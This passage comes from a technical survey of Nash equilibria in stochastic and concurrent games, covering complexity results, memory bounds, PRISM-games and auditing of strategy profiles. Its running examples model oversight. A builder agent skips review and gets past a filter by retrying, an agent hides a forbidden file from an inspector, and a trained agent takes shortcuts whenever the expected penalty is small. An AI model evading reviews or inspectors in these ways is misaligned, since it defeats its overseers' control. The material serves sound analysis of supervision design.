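Square roots also arise in discounted games, where agents collect rewards over time and later rewards count for less. This objective is common in reinforcement learning. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) shows that if the numbers defining such a game are rational, two agents always have a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three agents, the only stationary equilibrium may have irrational probabilities, and with four, finding a stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem.

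### A fixed amount of memory

Requiring memoryless strategies is a severe restriction. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* calls it absurd to make a robot repeat the same action whenever it returns to a location.

Ummels and Wojtczak extend their results to strategies with any fixed number *k* of memory states. The algorithm guesses how the memory changes at each vertex, pairs every vertex with every memory state, and searches the enlarged arena for a positional or stationary equilibrium. For fixed *k*, the search remains in NP for pure strategies and in PSPACE for randomised ones.

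The number of profiles grows quickly with the number of memory states. The original release example has 8 positional profiles. With two shared memory states, there are 2¹⁴ ways to update the memory and 2⁶ ways to choose the moves, for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 profiles in total. An analyst can try *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there is no computable bound on how far the search must go.

### Accepting small gains from deviating

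An ε-Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, so coin tosses need not be exact. In the server example with ε = 0.01, the supervisor may give the planner the slot with any probability between 0.49 and 0.51.

*ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* gives an algorithm for games in which payoffs depend only on the terminal vertex reached. It assumes a promise that one of two cases holds:

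- Some exact stationary equilibrium has payoffs in the required ranges.
- No stationary ε-equilibrium has payoffs within ε of those ranges.

The algorithm determines which case holds. If neither holds, it may give either answer. In the first case, it can also produce an ε-equilibrium whose payoffs are within ε of the ranges.

The method guesses a profile and then uses an NP solver to check whether any agent could gain too much, which places the problem in NP^NP. The problem is NP-hard even with two agents, but the hardness proof uses a tolerance ε that shrinks exponentially with the number of variables in a formula. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The proof therefore does not show that the problem is hard for a fixed tolerance such as 0.01.

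The main obstacle is writing down the guessed profile. The paper constructs a five-agent game in which an exact equilibrium requires the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on, each the square of the one before. At each stage, one agent randomises between two branches, so both must give it the same payoff. The payoff is the new probability on one branch and the square of the old probability on the other. After 30 stages, the probability is 1/2 to the power 2³⁰, which takes more than a billion binary digits to write out. The algorithm uses floating-point numbers, which store the exponent separately in about 30 binary digits.

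In this game, replacing the tiniest probabilities with zero can still leave an ε-equilibrium. The paper conjectures that approximate equilibria never need such small probabilities. If so, an ordinary table of fractions would be enough to describe one, and the problem would be in NP.

The approximation weakens the probability-one requirement, because the algorithm may return a profile in which a specification holds only with probability 1 − ε. In the server example with a fair coin, the planner gets 1/2 whether it waits or leaves. A profile in which it leaves with probability 0.01 is therefore also stable, but the supervisor's payoff is then 0.99. If the owners restart the system every day under this profile, the probability of a hundred days without a violation is about 0.37.

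An auditor can separately check whether every safety specification holds with probability one under the returned profile. Here the auditor would see the "leave" arrow and reject the profile, but other profiles might still pass.

Tolerating small gains can also help distinguish a small leak from one that the builder can exploit until it succeeds. The filter that let through 1 per cent of unreviewed changes and otherwise revoked the builder's access left no exact equilibrium with the payoffs 0, 1, 1. With ε = 0.01, those payoffs are possible, because the builder gains only 0.01 by skipping review. They remain impossible if the filter allows retries, because the builder can then raise its payoff from 0 to 1.

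### Agents that consider only the best or worst outcome

Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, change what the agents maximise instead of restricting their strategies. They study games in which payoffs depend on the terminal vertex reached, with 0 for a run that never ends. An extreme pessimist judges a profile by the lowest payoff it can receive with positive probability, and an extreme optimist by the highest. (If a payoff can take infinitely many values, the exact definitions use the highest level that it almost surely reaches or exceeds and the lowest level that it almost surely does not exceed.)

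Their example is a choice between one dollar for certain and a lottery with a 1/40 chance of paying 40 dollars. Both average one dollar. The pessimist values the lottery at 0 and takes the dollar, while the optimist values it at 40 and plays, however unlikely the prize is.

These attitudes are the two ends of a scale that economists call entropic risk. It values a random payoff *X* at

−(1/ρ) · ln E[e^(−ρ*X*)],

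where E is the average and ρ measures aversion to risk. As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. For the lottery, it is about 0.025 at ρ = 1 and about 36.3 at ρ = −1. It tends to the pessimist's 0 as ρ grows and to the optimist's 40 as ρ falls.

Moderate risk aversion does not make the equilibrium question decidable. If each run counts only as a success or a failure, then for any finite ρ a higher probability of success gives a higher entropic value. The agents therefore rank their strategies as they would without risk aversion, and the equilibria are the same.

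The extreme measures do change the equilibria. For a specification that either holds or fails, a pessimist's value is 1 if it holds with probability one and 0 otherwise. An optimist's value is 1 if it holds with any positive probability. The table applies both measures to a builder that skips review.

| What happens at the gate | Probability that the builder succeeds | Value to a pessimist | Value to an optimist |
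|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can block for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A filter lets 1% through and otherwise revokes access | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| A filter lets 1% through and otherwise allows a retry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pessimistic builder is indifferent between submitting for review and trying to get past the revoking filter, because it values certain failure and a 99 per cent chance of failure equally. Always submitting for review is therefore an equilibrium strategy, but the equilibrium gives only weak protection against such a builder.

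Brice and colleagues prove that deciding whether an equilibrium with required values exists is NP-complete when every agent is an extreme pessimist or optimist. The problem remains NP-complete if the agents must use pure, stationary or positional strategies. If all the agents are optimists, it is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Allowing more arrows never lowers an optimist's best possible outcome, so the algorithm can start with every arrow and delete only those that lead to forbidden payoffs or profitable deviations.

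The undecidability proof relies on watchers that react to exact probabilities, so it no longer works when the watchers are pessimistic or optimistic. A watcher may succeed or fail whether it quits or stays. A pessimistic watcher therefore values both choices at 0, and an optimistic one values both at 1, whatever number the designated agent shows. Neither has a reason to punish an error in the arithmetic.

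This explains why the old proof fails, but an algorithm also needs a limit on memory. Brice and colleagues show that with *n* vertices and *p* agents, *n*(3*p* − 2) + *p* + 1 memory states are always enough, or 2,811 for 100 vertices and 10 agents. The algorithm can therefore guess a complete set of tables and check it in polynomial time.

One example, retold here with two pessimists who pass an unpleasant task back and forth, shows what the memory is for. Whoever does the task gets 1 and the other gets 2, but both get 0 if nobody ever does it. For each to have a worst outcome of exactly 1, the first must do the task in some runs and the second in others. If the first agent decides by a private coin toss, it can ignore the coin, always pass the task on and get 2. If a chance vertex tosses the coin publicly, both agents can see whose turn it is, and if that agent refuses, the other refuses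 too, leaving both with 0.

A pessimist with value 1 gains by deviating only if it can almost surely get more than 1. To deter it, the profile needs just one possible run in which it gets 1 and cannot secure more by deviating. The memory records which agents still need to be deterred in the current run. When chance or an agent's coin toss splits the run, the profile divides these agents among the branches, so only a few different groups occur. The remaining memory states handle punishments and runs in which no agent still needs to be deterred.

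### Whether trained agents fit these descriptions

Brice and colleagues suggest modelling safety-critical agents as pessimists, and hackers and agents that can restart until they succeed as optimists. An agent that maximises expected reward, the usual aim of reinforcement learning, is neither. Such an agent plays the lottery if the prize rises from 40 to 41 dollars, but takes the certain dollar if the prize falls to 39. In both cases, the pessimist takes the dollar and the optimist plays.

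A large penalty for violations makes a trained agent more cautious but does not make it an extreme pessimist. If a shortcut adds 1 to the agent's reward and a violation subtracts 1,000, taking the shortcut increases the reward on average whenever the risk of a violation is below one in a thousand. Rare violations may also be missing from the training data. A violation that occurs once in a million runs has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 100,000 training runs.

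Optimism is a better approximation when agents can retry without limit or penalty, as with the filter that does not revoke access. But an analyst can include the retries in the arena and keep expected success as the measure, which also covers cases where retries are limited or carry a penalty.

Pessimism fits best when a designer writes the decision rule directly, as in a program that rejects any plan that could lead to a violation. The problem remains undecidable if only the supervisor is a pessimist and the other agents maximise expected success. A pessimistic supervisor's value is 1 exactly when its specification holds with probability one, so the question is the same as before.

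### What a negative answer means

| What the analyst searches for | Cost | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Positional equilibrium | NP-complete | An equilibrium with coin tosses or memory may still exist |
| Stationary equilibrium | NP-hard and in PSPACE; ∃R-complete for terminal payoffs | An equilibrium with memory may still exist |
| Equilibrium with *k* memory states, for a fixed *k* | in NP if pure, in PSPACE if randomised | An equilibrium with more memory, perhaps infinite, may still exist |
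| Stationary ε-equilibrium, under the promise | NP-hard and in NP^NP | No stationary ε-equilibrium has payoffs within ε of the required ranges; without the promise, "no" rules out only exact stationary equilibria |
| Equilibrium among extreme pessimists and optimists | NP-complete; P-complete if all are optimists | No strategies of any kind give such an equilibrium, but agents that maximise expected success may still have one |

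## Agents that act at the same time

All the results so far assume that agents take turns. When the builder skipped review, the operator saw the change arrive at the gate and could block it. Agents on separate machines often act without seeing one another's latest move, and this can change what they achieve. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) models a customer who sometimes doesn't pay and service providers who warn one another about non-payment. If the customer deals with one provider at a time, the warning can reach the next provider before the customer does. A customer who sends several requests at once obtains more services without paying.

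In a concurrent stochastic game, all agents pick their actions at the same time, and the combination of actions determines the probability of moving to each possible next vertex. A turn-based arena is the special case in which at most one agent has a real choice at each vertex. Writing down a concurrent game can take a lot of space, because 20 agents with two actions each have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations at a single vertex. As before, every agent sees the whole history, which now includes everyone's earlier actions.

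### When all the specifications can hold

The argument for the all-ones case works almost unchanged when agents act at the same time. The imaginary controller now picks an action for every agent at each vertex, so the game is again an MDP. The same algorithm finds a pure finite-state plan whenever some profile makes every specification hold almost surely. Each agent then runs its own copy of the plan's machine and carries out only its own actions. The copies stay synchronized because they read the same vertices. As before, the result is automatically a Nash equilibrium.

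It matters that the plan is pure, because agents that randomize separately cannot coordinate their random choices. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two users share a radio channel and each has enough energy for one transmission. A user that transmits alone succeeds, but if both transmit at once, each succeeds only with probability *q*. If the first user waits until the second has transmitted, both succeed with probability 1. If each user instead tosses a private fair coin in every time slot to decide whether to transmit, until at least one does, they collide with probability 1/3. For *q* = 1/2, each then succeeds with probability 5/6.

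### Punishing an agent whose move is hidden

When agents act at the same time, a payoff list that contains a zero can stop being an equilibrium list. Suppose the builder can skip review through either of two gates. The operator can guard only one, and both agents must choose a gate at the same moment. A guarded gate blocks the change for good, and an unguarded one lets it go live. If the operator always guards the same gate, the builder uses the other and succeeds. The operator can lower the builder's chance of success to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin to pick the gate, but no strategy lowers it further. The builder's value was 0 when the operator could see the change arrive, but it is now 1/2, so the list 0, 1, 1 is no longer an equilibrium list.

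In some games, an opponent who chooses at random can reduce the probability that an agent meets its safety specification to 0, even when no pure strategy can. Suppose an agent hides a forbidden file in one of two folders every hour while an inspector opens one of them, and the agent's safety specification is that the inspector never finds the file. An agent that knows a pure inspection plan can evade it forever. If the inspector instead picks a folder each hour by tossing a fair coin, the file stays hidden for *n* hours with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the inspector eventually finds it with probability one.

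*Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* points out that agents who jointly punish another agent may have no common source of randomness, so treating them as a single opponent can overstate what they can do. Suppose an agent hides a file once, in one of two folders, and two inspectors find it only if they both open that folder. The inspectors can guarantee a 1/2 probability of finding the file if they share a coin, but only 1/4 if they flip separate coins.

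Agents that see only the vertices and not the actions may not even know whom to punish. If a release fails because one of two agents withheld its approval, the failure doesn't show which one did.

### Probability one and the limit of one

In turn-based games with parity specifications, the other agents can hold a deviating agent to exactly its value, but with simultaneous moves they may only be able to come arbitrarily close. The standard example is the game hide-or-run. A runner hiding behind a bush wants to get home, and a thrower with a single snowball wants to keep the runner from ever doing so. In each round, both choose their moves at the same time.

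| | Thrower waits | Thrower throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | another round follows | the snowball misses and the runner gets home |
| Runner runs | the runner gets home | the snowball hits and the runner never gets home |

A software agent that must restart a server to install a patch is in the runner's position if an attacker has one exploit that works only during a restart.

Suppose the runner runs with probability ε in each round. If the thrower throws in round *n*, the runner is still behind the bush at the start of that round with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, and then runs into the snowball with probability ε. So

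Pr(runner gets home) = 1 − ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 1 − ε.

If the thrower never throws, the runner almost surely gets home. The runner can therefore guarantee a probability of at least 0.99 of getting home with ε = 0.01, and at least 0.999 with ε = 0.001. If the thrower never throws, the game lasts an average of 100 rounds in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

But no strategy guarantees that the runner wins with probability 1, even though the runner's value is 1. If the strategy gives running a positive probability in any round while the thrower waits, the thrower can throw in the first such round and may hit the runner. If it never does, the thrower can wait forever and the runner never wins.

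The version with a deadline shows why the runner's chance of getting home stays below one. Suppose the runner must be home within *n* rounds. Each player then has *n* + 1 possible plans, since they can act in one of the *n* rounds or never act. The runner fails exactly when both have picked the same plan. Each player does best by picking a plan uniformly at random, so the runner gets home with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 0.9 for 9 rounds and 0.99 for 99. Without a deadline there are infinitely many plans, so neither player can pick uniformly among them.

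*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) cites hide-or-run as a game with no Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, the runner's payoff would have to be at least 1 − ε for every ε > 0, and therefore 1, which would leave the thrower with 0. But the thrower can answer any runner strategy with one that succeeds with positive probability.

The theorem on binary payoffs therefore fails for simultaneous moves. Suppose the runner runs immediately and the thrower waits. The runner gets 1 and the thrower gets 0. The thrower's value is also 0 at every vertex the run visits, so this profile has both properties that the theorem requires. In a turn-based game, adding punishments would turn it into an equilibrium. Here the thrower can gain by throwing, and any punishment comes too late because both agents act at the same time.

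An approximate equilibrium is still possible. If the runner runs with probability 0.01 in each round and the thrower waits, the payoffs are exactly 1 and 0, and the thrower could gain at most 0.01 by deviating. He and Parker measure this shortfall with what they call the Nash margin. For each agent and each vertex, they take the agent's current payoff minus the best payoff it could get by deviating. The margin is the smallest of these differences, and it is 0 for an equilibrium. Hide-or-run has profiles with margins of −0.01, −0.001 and so on, but none with margin 0.

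Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) recall in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that the side trying to keep the token away from a target always has an optimal strategy, which can be stationary. Only the side trying to reach the target may lack one, as the runner does. An agent with a safety specification is on the avoiding side, so if a supervisor's safety specification has value 1, the supervisor can secure it with probability exactly one, even when all the other agents work against it.

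### Which games have an equilibrium

Secchi and Sudderth (2001), in *Stay-in-a-Set Games*, proved that an exact equilibrium always exists if every agent has a safety specification. In hide-or-run, the runner gains by delaying its run but loses if it never runs. An agent that only has to stay in a set faces no such conflict. As in turn-based games, the equilibrium may need memory.

If every agent has a reachability specification, a stationary ε-equilibrium exists for every positive ε. It is not known whether an exact equilibrium always exists. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, note that an earlier claimed two-agent counterexample was flawed.

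Hide-or-run does not settle the question, because the thrower's goal of keeping the runner from home forever is a safety specification. If the thrower's goal were instead to hit the runner, there would be an exact equilibrium in which the thrower throws at once and the runner always hides. The runner gets home, and the thrower cannot do better because it cannot hit a runner that never leaves the bush.

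### PRISM-games

Kwiatkowska and colleagues added simultaneous moves and equilibria to PRISM-games, an existing tool for verifying stochastic games. The tool looks for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no agent can gain by deviating from any vertex, including vertices that the run never reaches. Among these it selects one with the highest total payoff (a social-welfare-optimal equilibrium), or the lowest total if the agents are minimizing. If each agent's payoff is the probability that its specification holds, a total of 2 for two agents means that both specifications hold with probability one. A total of 1.9 might mean 1 and 0.9, so a high total does not guarantee probability one for either agent.

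For goals with a deadline, the tool works backwards from the last step. At each vertex, it combines the transition probabilities with the payoffs already computed for the next vertices. This gives a one-round game, represented by a table with one entry for each pair of actions. A solver lists the equilibria of this game, and the tool keeps one with the highest total payoff. For goals without a deadline, the tool repeats the calculation until the totals hardly change.

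Listing the equilibria takes a lot of computation. If each side has *n* actions, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² ways to choose which actions the two sides play with positive probability. For 16 actions, this is more than 4.2 billion.

The method also limits models to two coalitions of agents, each with one goal. If the goals have no deadline, both must be settled with probability one under every possible profile, because otherwise the computed values may oscillate forever. This requirement excludes hide-or-run, where the runner can hide and the thrower can wait indefinitely. It also excludes most "never crash" rules, although a modeller can often use "no crash before reaching the goal" instead.

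For goals without a deadline, the tool computes approximate equilibria and gives no bound on the numerical error. A computed payoff of 1 therefore does not prove that a specification holds with probability one. In their case studies with such goals, Kwiatkowska and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by deviating from each computed profile, and the gain was always 0.

In one of these studies, two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each tries to reach the other's corner without crashing. Obstacles divert a robot to a neighbouring direction with probability 0.25. A robot that prepares for a hostile partner can guarantee success with a probability of only about 0.91 on a 5 × 5 grid and 0.96 on a 20 × 20 grid. In the equilibrium, both robots succeed with probability 1 on every grid of at least 4 × 4, because they have time to avoid each other.

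Deadlines make this harder. If the grid has an odd side and the deadline allows only a small detour, one robot takes the diagonal and the other goes round. If both took the diagonal, they would often crash, so either could gain by going round. If both went round, either could gain by taking the diagonal.

Another study concerns Aloha, a protocol for sharing a radio channel. Three users each try to send a packet before a deadline, and a user whose attempt fails waits a random number of time slots before trying again. One user plays against a coalition of the other two. When there is plenty of time, the two sides cooperate by sending in different slots. In a version with two users, one user first lets the other send alone. If that attempt fails, both send at once, because this is best for each of them with so little time left.

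The table gives the sizes of the smallest and largest models in these two studies and the time the tool took to find an equilibrium with a deadline.

| Model | States | Transitions | Solution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 4 × 4 grid, 4 steps | 226 | 6,610 | 0.1 seconds |
| Robots, 24 × 24 grid, 24 steps | 330,626 | 23,049,650 | 29 minutes |
| Aloha, smallest | 3,519 | 5,839 | 0.4 seconds |
| Aloha, largest | 2,237,981 | 9,561,201 | 2.4 minutes |

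The largest Aloha model has almost seven times as many states as the largest robot model, but the tool solves it much faster because the users have only one available action in most of its states. When agents can choose between actions in almost every state, the tool can compute equilibria within two hours only for models with up to tens of thousands of states, for most goals.

*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models that give each transition probability only as a range. An equilibrium in these models must be stable for every value in the ranges. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for each exact choice of values. For example, if a single agent must choose between a tool that works with probability 0.5 and one that works with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, neither choice is best across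 the whole range.

This problem does not arise for finite-state profiles in which every agent succeeds with probability one, because He and Parker require the support to be the same throughout the ranges.

### What approximate answers cost

PRISM-games looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but an analyst may want one where each agent's payoff lies in a given range. *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* solves an approximate version of this problem for games that end with probability one, with any number of agents and no restriction on their strategies. The algorithm takes exponential time, and the problem is PSPACE-hard even for turn-based games.

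The method relies on late moves having little effect in such a game. Let *N* be the number of vertices where the game can continue and *p* the smallest non-zero transition probability. As with repeated attempts to reach a target, the probability that the game is still running after *kN* steps is at most (1 − *p*ᴺ)ᵏ.

The agents can therefore follow an exact equilibrium for a fixed number of steps and then switch to memoryless strategies, with only small changes to their payoffs and to what they could gain by deviating. The algorithm searches for such strategy profiles by working backwards and recording two numbers for each agent, its payoff and the most it could get by deviating. It rounds these numbers so that only finitely many combinations remain.

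With *p* = 1/2, ε = 0.01 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives 153 steps before the switch for three vertices and 68,420 for ten. The paper also shows that the exact question remains NP-complete in these games for extreme pessimists and optimists.

Asadi and Chatterjee study the more basic problem of computing the value of a game between two opponents. An analyst needs this value to know how far a coalition with a shared coin can limit a deviating agent. In hide-or-run, the runner needed a probability of 0.01 to come within 0.01 of its value. In larger games, near-optimal strategies may need probabilities as small as 1/2^(2ⁿ), where *n* grows with the size of the game. Writing such a strategy as a table of ordinary fractions takes exponential space.

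Earlier work avoided this by storing the probabilities in floating-point form, but checking a strategy then required a solver for NP problems. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that the solver is unnecessary, so approximating the value belongs to TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a short solution checkable in polynomial time. An auditor could therefore, in principle, confirm how low a coalition can keep an agent's value without seeing the full table for the punishment.

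Comparing the value with an exact threshold appears to be harder. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. Repeated squaring can give that number exponentially many digits, and no known polynomial-time method finds its sign.

### Checking an equilibrium when there is a deadline

Many of these difficulties disappear if the system stops after a fixed number of steps. An equilibrium then always exists, and a program can construct one by working backwards from the last step. Rajasekaran and Vardi therefore ask how hard it is to check whether a given profile is an equilibrium. In their model, each agent must reach a target before the deadline, and its strategy is a finite-state machine that may randomize.

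Checking whether the profile is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, even if the agents move in turns, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking whether it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE and so is probably easier, even though a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that meets stricter conditions.

Both problems are hard because a short input can describe a very large system. A deadline of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write, and the number of joint memory states grows exponentially with the number of agents. For a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a program can test each situation separately by checking whether an agent would gain by changing its action in that situation and then returning to its strategy. No test depends on the result of another, so the program can reuse the same memory for all of them.

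These local tests are too strict for a Nash equilibrium, which allows an agent to act against its own interest in situations that the run never reaches. For example, an operator may threaten to deploy and cause an outage if nobody ever triggers the threat. The program instead has to find each agent's best complete deviation from the start. It works backwards from the deadline, and each step uses the results of later steps.

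## What an auditor can check in a written-out profile

Auditing is easier when the agents take turns, there is no deadline, and the owners supply the strategies as finite-state machines. An auditor can then decide exactly whether the machines form a Nash equilibrium, even in an arena where no algorithm can decide whether a suitable equilibrium exists. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on how the owners write the machines down.

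### The audit procedure

The three-step check for positional profiles extends to machines with memory. The auditor first forms the product of the arena and the machines, as Ummels and Wojtczak define it. Its vertices are pairs (*v*, *m*) of an arena vertex *v* and a joint memory state *m*. When the token moves from *v* to *w*, the pair changes to (*w*, *m*′), where *m*′ is the update table's entry for *m* and *v*.

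Each pair contains all the information the machines use to choose a move, so the rest of the check works as before. The auditor computes each agent's payoff *z*ᵢ in the resulting Markov chain and its highest success probability *r*ᵢ in the MDP where only that agent can change its moves. The profile passes if *r*ᵢ ≤ *z*ᵢ for every agent.

An agent can always keep its old strategy, so *r*ᵢ is never below *z*ᵢ, and a profile passes only if the two are equal. If a profile fails, the calculation also produces a profitable deviation. For parity specifications, this deviation is one arrow per pair, so the designers can see which moves to deter.

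Each step takes time polynomial in the number of pairs. A graph search of the Markov chain finds the parts that the token can never leave and that contain no smaller such part. The token almost surely ends up in one of these parts and visits every pair in it infinitely often, so an agent's lowest priority there determines whether the agent succeeds. Solving a system of linear equations, one per pair, then gives the probability that the token ends up in a part where the agent succeeds.

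The auditor first finds the end components of the MDP where the freed agent succeeds. The other agents' probabilities are now fixed numbers, so the conditions on the upper bounds *r*(*v*) from the search for stationary profiles form a linear program. The smallest bounds that satisfy these conditions are the agent's highest success probabilities, and known algorithms find them in polynomial time. With *k* agents, the auditor analyses one Markov chain and *k* MDPs in total. The audit also takes polynomial time for Streett, Rabin and Muller specifications, although testing whether a binary list is an equilibrium list is much harder for these specifications.

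The auditor has to compare *r*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ as exact fractions. In the server example with a fair coin, waiting and leaving both give the planner exactly 1/2, so a tiny rounding error could reverse the verdict. For binary payoffs, the auditor needs no arithmetic. An agent with payoff 1 passes automatically, and an agent with payoff 0 passes if, once freed, it cannot reach any end component where it succeeds.

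### An equilibrium that needs one bit

The deployment-slot example is small enough to audit by hand. Two agents, A and B, both want a slot that only one can have, and the coordinator succeeds only if neither appeals.

| Vertex | Who moves | Where the token goes |
|---|---|---|
| a (start) | A | "accept" leads to b, "appeal" leads to x |
| b | B | "accept" leads to none, "appeal" leads to x |
| x | coordinator | one arrow leads to slot A, the other to slot B |
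| none | no choice | none, forever (the coordinator succeeds) |
| slot A | no choice | slot A, forever (A succeeds) |
| slot B | no choice | slot B, forever (B succeeds) |

In the profile, A and B always accept. The coordinator's machine has one bit, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the token visits b. At x, the coordinator gives the slot to B if the bit is 0 and to A if it is 1, so whoever appealed gets nothing.

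The product has twelve pairs. If everyone follows the profile, the token goes from (a, 0) to (b, 0) and then to (none, 1), so the payoff is 1 for the coordinator and 0 for both A and B. The table shows what happens when the auditor frees each agent.

| Freed agent | Where the token can end | Best payoff *r* | Payoff *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | none | 1 | 1 |
| A | none, slot B | 0 | 0 |
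| B | none, slot A | 0 | 0 |

No agent gains, so the profile passes.

Without the bit, the coordinator cannot deter both agents, even if we tolerate small gains. If the coordinator gives the slot to B with probability *y* whenever the token reaches x, A gains 1 − *y* by appealing and B gains *y*, so at least one of them gains 1/2 or more.

In the theorem on binary payoffs, "finite-state" therefore cannot be strengthened to "memoryless", even for an arena with six vertices and no chance.

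### How large the product gets

If each agent has its own machine, the number of joint memory states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Eight machines with five states each have up to 390,625 joint states. In an arena with 100 vertices, the product then has up to about 39 million pairs, even though the owners' tables fit on a few pages.

Bruyère and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, prove that this growth makes the audit hard even without chance. Checking a profile with one machine per agent is PSPACE-complete. Their proof simulates a computer with a limited tape. Each cell has its own agent, whose memory state is the letter in that cell. The current vertex records the read-write head's position and the control unit's state. At each step, the agent for the current cell updates its letter and moves the token.

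An additional agent decides at the start whether to run the computation or end the game. Its machine in the profile ends the game, but the agent would prefer a run in which the computation accepts its input. The profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the computation does not accept. To check this, an auditor may have to follow the computation for exponentially many steps.

The check takes much less computation if one machine describes the whole profile. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) shows that it then takes polynomial time for parity specifications without chance. The owners can produce such a machine by giving all the agents the same update table and letting only their next-move tables differ. Their copies of the memory then stay synchronised, so eight copies of a five-state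 machine have only five joint states. Ummels and Wojtczak's punishment construction can use a shared memory of this kind, so an auditor can require this format without ruling out any binary payoff lists.

Specifications that need automata also enlarge the product in an audit, but less than in a search for an equilibrium. A search has to track all the specifications at once, so the sizes of the automata multiply. In an audit, the machines are already fixed and agent *i*'s payoff depends only on its own specification, so the auditor can check each agent separately. With ten three-state automata, the auditor runs ten checks, each on a product three times as large as it would be without an automaton.

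The agents' own machines may still have to track several specifications to choose their moves. If ten agents have different safety specifications and the machines keep one violation bit for each, the bits have up to 1,024 combinations.

The automata can also be large. *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (2020) converts each temporal-logic formula into an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. For scale, 2 to the power 2⁵ is about 4.3 billion. Simple rules about order stay far below this limit (the automaton for the investment rule has three states), so an auditor should check the size of the actual automaton.

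In the same paper, each agent's machine runs the agreed path in parallel with one punishing machine for each possible deviator. Running machines in parallel multiplies their sizes, so a ten-state path with five three-state punishing machines can need 10 · 3⁵ = 2,430 states. If the arena already includes the automata and if the specifications are in parity form, the punishments are positional, and the machine needs only one extra state per deviator.

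When there is no randomness, even smaller machines are sometimes enough. *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games* (Main, 2023) shows how to turn any equilibrium into a finite-state one in which every agent that succeeded before still succeeds, and agents that failed before may succeed too. The table gives how many memory states are always enough for *n* agents in an arena with |V| vertices. A co-Büchi specification requires the run to visit certain vertices only finitely often.

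| Specifications | Memory states | Ten agents, 1,000 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | *n*² | 100 |
| Safety | *n*² + 2*n* | 120 |
| Büchi | \|V\| + *n*² + *n* | 1,110 |
| Co-Büchi | \|V\| + 2*n* | 1,020 |

The first two bounds do not depend on the size of the arena. This is possible because some deviations are harmless and need no punishment, so the machines do not have to store the whole planned path to recognise every wrong move. The tables still grow with the arena, since they have an entry for every combination of vertex and memory state.

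For Büchi specifications, any bound on the memory needed must depend on the arena. Main gives a family of two-agent games in which the second agent succeeds only in equilibria whose memory grows in proportion to the number of vertices.

### Coin tosses instead of memory

Agents can sometimes choose at random instead of using memory. For example, the operator that has to keep releasing to two customers can alternate between them or toss a fair coin for each release, and either method satisfies both customers' specifications with probability one. Under alternation, a customer never misses two releases in a row, but with a fair coin, a customer misses any given ten releases with probability 1/1,024.

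Alluwaym and colleagues use this idea to build stationary equilibria in arenas without chance. Their algorithm works backwards from a part of the arena that the token cannot leave. If all the agents there choose uniformly at random, the token almost surely visits every vertex of that part infinitely often. Agents with reachability or Büchi targets in that part therefore succeed, and agents with a safety specification fail if that part contains a vertex that is unsafe for them.

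Before settling on these random choices, the algorithm looks for a failing agent that could secure success inside a smaller region, whatever the others do there. If it finds one, it fixes that agent's arrows in the region first. It then extends the profile to earlier vertices. If an agent can move to a vertex from which it is already known to succeed, it does so. Otherwise, the algorithm deletes the agent's arrows to vertices from which the agent fails, as long as one arrow remains. These deletions can create new parts that the token cannot leave, and the procedure repeats.

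The resulting profile is subgame-perfect and gives every agent a payoff of 0 or 1 from every vertex. If the token can never leave a target or an unsafe vertex, the agents do not need to randomise.

The deployment-slot arena satisfies this last condition, so it has a positional equilibrium. The coordinator fails whichever arrow it takes at x, so the algorithm deletes one of the two. If the remaining arrow leads to slot A, A appeals and the payoffs are 0, 1, 0. If it leads to slot B, B gets the slot and the payoffs are 0, 0, 1. Randomisation can replace memory when any equilibrium is acceptable, but an owner who wants the payoffs 1, 0, 0 still needs the bit of memory.

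For slightly more complex specifications, a memoryless equilibrium may not exist at all. Alluwaym and colleagues describe a game in which two agents take turns, each choosing between two options. Their Muller specifications have the following effects:

- If both agents keep using both of their options, both fail.
- If only one agent eventually sticks to a single option, that agent succeeds and the other fails.
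- If both stick to a single option, the first agent succeeds for two of the four combinations and the second for the other two. Either agent can turn failure into success by switching.

If both agents randomise, each would gain by sticking to one option. If only one randomises, it fails, but it could succeed by choosing the right fixed option. If neither randomises, the one that fails would gain by switching. So no memoryless profile is an equilibrium, although the general existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium with finite memory.

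### Tables that people can read

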